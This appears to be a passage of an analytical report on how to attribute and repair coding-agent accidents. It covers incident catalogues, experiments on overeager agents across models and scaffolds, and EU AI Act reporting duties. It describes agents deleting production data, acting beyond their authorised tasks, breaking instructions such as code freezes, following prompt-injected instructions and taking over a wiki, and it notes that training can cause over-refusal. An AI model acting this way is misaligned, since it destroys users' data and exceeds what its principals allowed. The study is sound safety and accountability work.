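Al Hasan and Biswas recognise this problem and tried to separate the layers in 15 issues drawn from the three most common factors. They assigned nine to the model and six to the scaffold, a result they call preliminary. The sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the model's true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. They had no separate category for permissions or the platform, and they counted "unauthorized operations" as scaffold failures, though another coder could easily have assigned them to the model.

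### A catalogue of reported incidents

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports about many kinds of agent and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records. Two reports conflicted with their sources. One was a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

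After these checks, 199 incidents qualified for the catalogue. Two language models labelled each one with a main cause, and a third settled disagreements. Of these incidents, 67 involved coding agents.

| Main cause | Coding-agent incidents | Layers that could be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions hidden in a web page, file or message | 27 | Model, scaffold |
| Acted on the wrong database, path or other target | 21 | Model, scaffold, permissions |
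| Took a high-impact action without a confirmation or limit | 6 | Scaffold, permissions, platform |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 6 | Model, scaffold |
| Used a malicious or altered tool | 4 | Scaffold, permissions |
| Made an error worse while recovering from it | 2 | Model, permissions |
| Went beyond its task | 1 | Model, permissions |

Wang and colleagues don't sort the causes by layer, and most causes could involve more than one layer, as the last column suggests. The largest group, hidden instructions (known as prompt injection), is also a poor guide to accidents, because it consists mainly of researchers' demonstrations on commercial products. Across all kinds of agent, only two of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm were prompt injections. The most common causes of those 72 incidents were a wrong target (23) and a high-impact action without a check (21).

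The rules for choosing a cause also make blaming the model more likely. Wang and colleagues included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and they excluded failures of the vendor's own infrastructure. When several causes fitted, the labelling models chose the one closest to the agent's decision. They could choose "unchecked authority", the category for actions without a confirmation or limit, only when no other cause applied. For example, the DataTalks.Club deletion is labelled as a wrong target, which leaves out the automatic approval that let the command run.

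How a broken code freeze is labelled depends heavily on the label's purpose. The labelling guide uses breaking a freeze as its example of disregarding an instruction. But when the same researchers recreated the Replit incident as an experiment, they tested whether the shared database was the cause.

The labels are also too uncertain to rank the two leading causes, which are only two incidents apart. One of the researchers checked 30 labels and agreed with all of them. But a language model that relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels chose a different cause for 17 of them.

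### Studies of agent traces

Researchers who study traces can include runs that nobody complained about. Huo and colleagues describe a study by Bouzenia and co-authors that looked for recurring patterns of bad behaviour in 120 recorded single-agent runs. They also mention MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, which its creators used to label more than 1,600 traces.

Such catalogues classify behaviour, but knowing the behaviour or the decisive step doesn't show which layer failed. The boundary between model and scaffold is especially unclear in multi-agent systems, where designers define each agent's role in text that a model must follow.

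The failed runs in these studies may also include ones where the agent just didn't finish its task. Failure modes that are common in those runs may not be common in incidents where an agent does damage, such as deleting a database.

### Changing the model or the scaffold

In controlled tests, researchers count every run, including the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues built 108 offline exercises from 96 of their incidents. Nearly all the exercises had a control version without the hazard blamed in the incident report. In the Replit exercise, the hazard is a software test suite that uses the live database. The researchers ran five models through the exercises in the same simple scaffold.

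*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ordinary requests across four scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands). It counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, that the request hadn't authorised. In one scenario, three of the four agents deleted the only copy of some production credentials when asked to tidy a folder. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, tested 20 pairings of scaffold and model 500 times each.

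| Experiment | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main test | Five models and 108 exercises, one scaffold | Harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. Differences between exercises explain 75% of the variation and differences between models 2% |
| Wang and colleagues, product test | Two models, each in a commercial scaffold and in the researchers' own | GPT-5.6 Sol: harm in 3 of 30 runs in both. Claude Sonnet 4.6: 3 of 30 in Claude Code, 4 of 30 in the researchers' scaffold |
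| Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | Six models, four scaffolds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the scaffold. The largest gap between models in one scaffold was 15.9 percentage points |
| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | Five models, four scaffolds | The scaffold explains 56.1% of the variation, the model 20.8%, and particular pairings of the two 23.1% |

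The percentages of variation can't be compared across experiments, because each depends on what else the researchers varied. Wang and colleagues used only one scaffold in their main test, so the scaffold explains none of the variation there. *SNARE* gives each pairing a single rate across all its scenarios, so its breakdown doesn't show differences between scenarios.

The model's 2% share also depends on which models Wang and colleagues chose. Their five models often behaved alike, with all five causing harm in 18 exercises and none causing harm in 51. Older or weaker models caused the reported harm in 23 of those 51 exercises, which were left unchanged. Including these models from the start would probably have increased the model's share.

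Wang and colleagues report harm in at most 1% of control runs, largely because they required that even a deliberately reckless agent do no harm once they had removed the hazard. Like the replay with a read-only database role, the result confirms that the hazard was necessary for the harm, but it doesn't show that the hazard mattered more than the model.

A second test gives better evidence about the model. The researchers stopped each of 208 harmful runs at its first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again with one change to its input. In 63 runs, removing the request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm whether it came early or late. In 42, the model nearly always repeated the harmful step, and none of the changes halved the harm, even a warning just before the step.

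Those 42 runs are the closest thing in these studies to a failure of the model alone. They include 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful runs but none of GPT-5.6 Luna's 34. How often the model is the main problem therefore depends on which model is used.

### How much the scaffold matters

The two experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 seem to conflict. Its rate varied about 25-fold across the scaffolds in *Overeager Coding Agents*, but Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between Claude Code and their own scaffold. However, their product test covered only ten exercises, and 12 of its 13 harmful runs came from one exercise, in which the agent copied placeholders for files stored in the cloud and then deleted the originals. The other nine produced too little harm to reveal a difference. They also switched off approval prompts in both commercial products, removing one of the main ways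 a scaffold can prevent harm.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, had an overeager rate of 0.2% to 4.5%, depending on the model. The other three scaffolds had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. Stopping to ask is a safeguard, but the overeager rate doesn't record whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that waits for an answer could score well partly because it does less.

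The order of the scaffolds wasn't stable either. In *SNARE*, OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any pairing, 57.2%, and Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest, 4.8%. *SNARE* steers each pairing towards the scenarios that most often make it overreach and adds small nudges towards overreach, so its rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work. Differences in models, scenarios and scoring could all have contributed to the reversal. Both experiments suggest that the scaffold matters a great deal, but they don't establish which scaffold is safest.

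The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Qu and colleagues ran paired scenarios in Claude Code with and without a prompt section stating what the user had authorised. The overeager rate was 0% with the section and 17.1% without it. An accident that looks like a model failure may therefore depend on what the user or the scaffold left out of the prompt. A test with clearly stated limits can also make an agent look safer than it would be with the vague requests people often write.

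None of these experiments gives a separate figure for permissions. Wang and colleagues come closest. They tested credentials with narrower access, but they combine the results with those for allowlists, blocklists and spending caps. For this group of defences, the five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs.

There is also little evidence on unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only one paper that measures them, *Overeager Coding Agents*. Developers test their own products too, but Qu and colleagues point out that such tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. Anthropic's comparison of manual and automatic approval, for example, covers only Claude Code, so it can't show how the same model would behave in another company's scaffold.

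Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same exercises, but Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of them and a setup error removed another 15. In the remaining 63, the model caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. That suggests an improvement, but the researchers couldn't measure the model on the exercises the filter blocked.

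### Why the counts don't give a ranking

A loss requires both a destructive command and enough access to carry it out, so both appear in nearly every reported deletion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents request a destructive command in 1% of 10,000 sessions. In 9,000 of the sessions the agent has narrow access, and the platform refuses all 90 destructive commands. In the other 1,000 the agent has broad access, and ten destructive commands cause data loss. The public hears only about the ten losses, and those reports can't show how often models request destructive commands or how much narrow access helps.

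Which layer appears to fail most often also depends on who reports failures and where. A user who complains on Claude Code's issue tracker is writing to the company that makes the agent, so they will naturally describe what the agent did wrong. Someone who finds they left a production key in a shared folder has less reason to post about it. Al Hasan and Biswas add that public trackers probably underrepresent business users and failures that companies resolve internally.

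Nobody outside the vendors knows how many sessions were run in total, including those without failures. A tool with 50 reported deletions in 10 million sessions is safer than one with 10 in 500,000, but a list of incidents would make it look five times worse. Wang and colleagues catalogued 53 incidents involving Anthropic and 50 involving OpenAI, more than for any other vendor. They think these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base, and both counts include incidents from the companies' own tests.

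Trends over time have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them more or become quicker to report incidents. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, reports of agents losing track of earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They suggest this may be because models could take in more text, but users don't consistently record which model version they used.

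Better models can be involved in more accidents because people trust them with more work. If a new model makes half as many destructive mistakes per task, but its users give it four times as many tasks on live systems, the number of destructive mistakes on those systems will double.

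## What should be corrected after each finding, and by whom?

A company can work out which layer to repair from a finding about its own accident, if the finding is specific enough for somebody to act on, but not from counts of past incidents. For example, the ticket company's administrators can act on the finding that the key in the development folder could delete production data.

### Matching findings to repairs

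The speeds in this table are rough estimates, since few companies publish how long such repairs take.

| Finding | Repair, and who makes it | Speed | Whom it protects | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests destructive actions too readily | The model developer trains the model and adds new tests | Weeks to months | Everyone who moves to the new model, though only partly | Fewer destructive requests over many fresh test runs, with no drop in useful work |
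| Nothing checked the command, or a rule had dropped out of the prompt | The agent vendor changes the scaffold | Days to weeks | Everyone who runs the updated version | The check stops the recorded command and variants of it, or the rule survives repeated compaction |
| A default made deletion immediate, or let development work reach live data | The platform provider changes the default | Days to months | Every customer the change covers, whichever agent they use | A test deletion is reversible by every route, or a change in development leaves live data alone |
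| The agent had more access than its task needed | The customer's administrators narrow the access | Minutes to days | One organisation | The new credential can't delete a test record, and normal work continues |

The customer's repair is usually the fastest but protects the fewest people. The ticket company's administrators can replace a production key with a read-only one in minutes if no other program depends on the old key. They should check that the engineers can still do their jobs, because otherwise somebody will soon put the old key back.

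A platform change protects even customers who don't know about the danger. How long the change takes depends on whether customers have to move anything. Railway extended its deletion delay to one more route within days, while Replit took more than ten months to retire the last of its shared databases.

The quickest scaffold fix is usually to reword the system prompt, which a vendor can change for all its users at once, but a bad change spreads just as fast. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even a better prompt is only an instruction, so it doesn't replace a missing check.

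Jiang and colleagues match causes to repairs in a similar way for their customer-service agent, and add two rules that accident investigators could adopt. If the judge that flagged a failure was wrong, they discard its verdict and correct the judge. If the infrastructure failed, such as through a timeout, they repair it and draw no conclusion about the model's quality. Likewise, an investigator who discovers that a replay failed because of a fault in the test copy should withdraw the finding before anyone trains a model on it.

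### What a model repair involves

Before using a failure for training, Jiang and colleagues look for evidence that the model repeats the error in the same context with working tools. They then cut the conversation at the model's first wrong decision and write the smallest correction the model could have justified from what it had seen by then. In their example, a tool reports only that a food order is "not picked up", and the model tells the customer the food is still being prepared. The correction removes the unsupported claim, but it can't insert the order's true status if that only became known later.

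The same rule would apply to a case like PocketOS. We now know that the volume held production data, but training the model on "don't delete this volume, it is production" would teach it to assert something it hadn't checked. It would be better to correct the earlier step, where the agent hit the credential mismatch and could have stopped to ask.

Training can also remove the fault by making the model useless. Jiang and colleagues tried a common method that shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one. Trained this way on their small set of corrections, the model immediately handed customers over to a human and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The model trained with the method they adopted passed 94.1%. A developer that trains a coding agent against unauthorised deletions therefore has to measure whether the model still completes the deletions users want.

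The test cases should also differ from the training cases. A model trained and tested on the PocketOS session may have learned only to leave Railway volumes alone. Jiang and colleagues keep the two sets apart. Before release, a new version must score at least as well as the deployed model and hold up in a live comparison with it, and a person must approve the release.

### Why enforced restrictions come first

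After an accident, the first repair should usually be an enforced restriction. If the production database rejects deletions from the agent's role, it rejects them from anyone using that role, including the next model, a tired engineer, or someone who has stolen the key. A restriction is also much quicker to confirm than an improvement in the model.

The company can also act before settling what was at fault. Narrowing the permissions on the ticket company's key makes sense whether the model ignored a rule or the scaffold dropped it.

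Some tasks need the power to delete, and for those the restriction has to take another form, such as a separate copy or a delay before deletion. A hasty repair can also destroy evidence. For high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes and edited log files among the alterations to consider. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but preserving evidence before a repair takes little effort. The ticket company can save the logs and record what the key allowed, then revoke the key the same afternoon.

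### Why a permissions fix doesn't close the model finding

A model that keeps requesting destructive actions will eventually do so on a system without the restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model requests an unwanted deletion in one session in 10,000. The ticket company runs 2,000 sessions a year, so its new read-only key prevents about one loss every five years. Across all its users, the model runs 50 million sessions a year and makes 5,000 such requests. If a tenth of those sessions can reach unprotected production data, about 500 of the requests succeed.

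Halving the model's failure rate would prevent 250 losses a year. If one platform hosts a fifth of the unprotected systems, a deletion delay there would make 100 of the original 500 losses recoverable. The ticket company is right to fix its key first, because it controls that repair and the repair removes nearly all of its own risk. But the model developer would be wrong to close the case just because the customer has fixed its key.

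The restriction can also hide the model's mistake, because once the database refuses the deletion, the only trace may be an error message that nobody reads. Customers who want the model fixed should log refused requests and send the serious ones to the vendor, with the input that led to them.

### What a wrong attribution costs

If the ticket company blames only the model and switches to another, the new model still has the old key, and the company may give it more freedom because it believes it has fixed the cause. If the fault was a platform that deleted data immediately, a model developer who trained the model to avoid deletions would make it less useful to every customer, and the platform would still be dangerous for people and scripts. Ezell and colleagues note that feedback rewarding harmless behaviour can lead a model to refuse too much.

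The harm from blaming only the user is harder to notice. A support team that records a deletion as user error has no reason to save the trace, replay it or tell the model developer, so the failure never becomes a training case or a test. If hundreds of customers blame themselves for the same failure, the developer's figures will make the model look safe. Grigorev at least published a detailed timeline with his apology, so others could see what Claude had proposed.

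Contracts encourage this mistake. Terms of service commonly make customers responsible for activity under their accounts, and a vendor can argue that this includes anything an agent does with a customer's credentials. Such a clause may determine who pays for the lost data, but it isn't evidence of why the model requested the deletion. The vendor still needs to investigate that before making a finding.

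There is a reasonable case for these clauses, because the customer alone decides which keys the agent can reach, and a vendor that had to pay for every loss would have to restrict its product severely. But the customer can't inspect the model's training or measure its failure rate. A fairer contract would leave the customer responsible for its credentials and require the vendor to keep the trace for a set period, investigate reported losses, and pass findings about the model to its developer. The last requirement matters when the agent vendor didn't make the model, as when PocketOS used Cursor with an Anthropic model.

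### What EU law requires of a model provider

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later.

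Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act on 27 July 2026, just before that date. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explanatory web page, says the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The model provider's reporting duty therefore still applies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one voluntary way for a provider to meet that duty. A provider that signs the Code agrees to file a first report within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 for serious harm to property. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the provider's response. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident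 is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The final report must include a root cause analysis describing the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. That would cover a dropped rule or a missing check, at least where it contributed to the output or was one of the provider's own safeguards. But the Code doesn't specifically require the analysis to cover the customer's permissions.

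The Code's definition of "resolved" also supports keeping a model finding open. An incident counts as resolved when the provider itself has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A customer switching to a key with narrower permissions wouldn't be enough. But the Code also lets the provider match its effort to the severity of the incident and "the degree of involvement of their model", which gives the provider a reason to attribute an accident to somebody else.

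Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about how providers monitor models already on the market. The AI Office also oversees AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, while national authorities oversee most others. The AI Office therefore covers both the model and the scaffold for Claude Code, but shares responsibility with national authorities for Cursor running Claude.

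### Whether a lost company database counts

A lost database could be a serious incident under the Act, but most such losses probably aren't. Article 3(49) limits the term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For an ordinary company, serious harm to property is the closest fit.

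The Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, so it is an imperfect guide to what a model provider must report. Under the draft, the seriousness of property damage depends on whether the property is still usable for its purpose, whether anyone can restore it, and how the damage affects livelihoods and related operations. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which suggests that the drafters weren't thinking of a customer table. By these tests PocketOS's loss was probably not serious, because Railway restored the data within days, although the trouble caused to the rental firms counts toward seriousness. A company that permanently lost its only record of who had bought tickets would have a stronger case that its loss was serious.

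Whose data was lost also matters. The draft gives the permanent loss of patient data or financial transactions as an example of irreversible disruption, but only where the loss disrupts critical infrastructure. If the table held personal data, losing it might infringe data-protection duties, but the draft would count only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale.

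The draft's test for causation is close to the but-for test, but it also accepts probable and indirect causes, so an agent's actions can still count as a cause when the agent had excess access. However, the draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users". A vendor could try to argue that every over-broad credential is such an error, but the argument would be weak if these errors are common in the vendor's own data, and so hardly unexpected.

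A provider can report an incident that does not meet the definition. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal test and notes that under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

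### How the provider finds out

The Code's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so no deadline applies if the provider never hears of the accident. This is a gap when the failure happens inside another firm's product. The provider may process the text of the destructive request without knowing that anything went wrong, because a deletion can look the same whether or not the user wanted it.

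Signatories agree to review media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell downstream companies and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents. They would find a case like PocketOS this way, since millions of people saw Crane's post, but not an accident at a small company that restored a backup, blamed its own engineer and told nobody. The provider must keep the information it gathers for at least five years, but the routine logs may be gone by the time it hears of the accident.

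The Act also lets companies that build on someone else's model complain formally to the Commission if they suspect the model's provider has broken its obligations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anysphere could complain about a model inside Cursor, but PocketOS, as a user of Cursor, probably couldn't. Complaining also means alleging a breach of the law, which most companies wouldn't want to do when all they have is a puzzling deletion.

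The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Incident reports should include any related pattern of near misses that the provider has detected. A refused attempt to delete a hospital's records might count as a near miss, but the provider would depend on the hospital or the agent vendor to tell it about the attempt.

Outside these rules, reporting is largely voluntary. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) called for stronger information-sharing requirements after the Hugging Face attack. As late as the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. A customer who wants the model developer to investigate should therefore send the trace to both the agent vendor and the developer before the logs expire.
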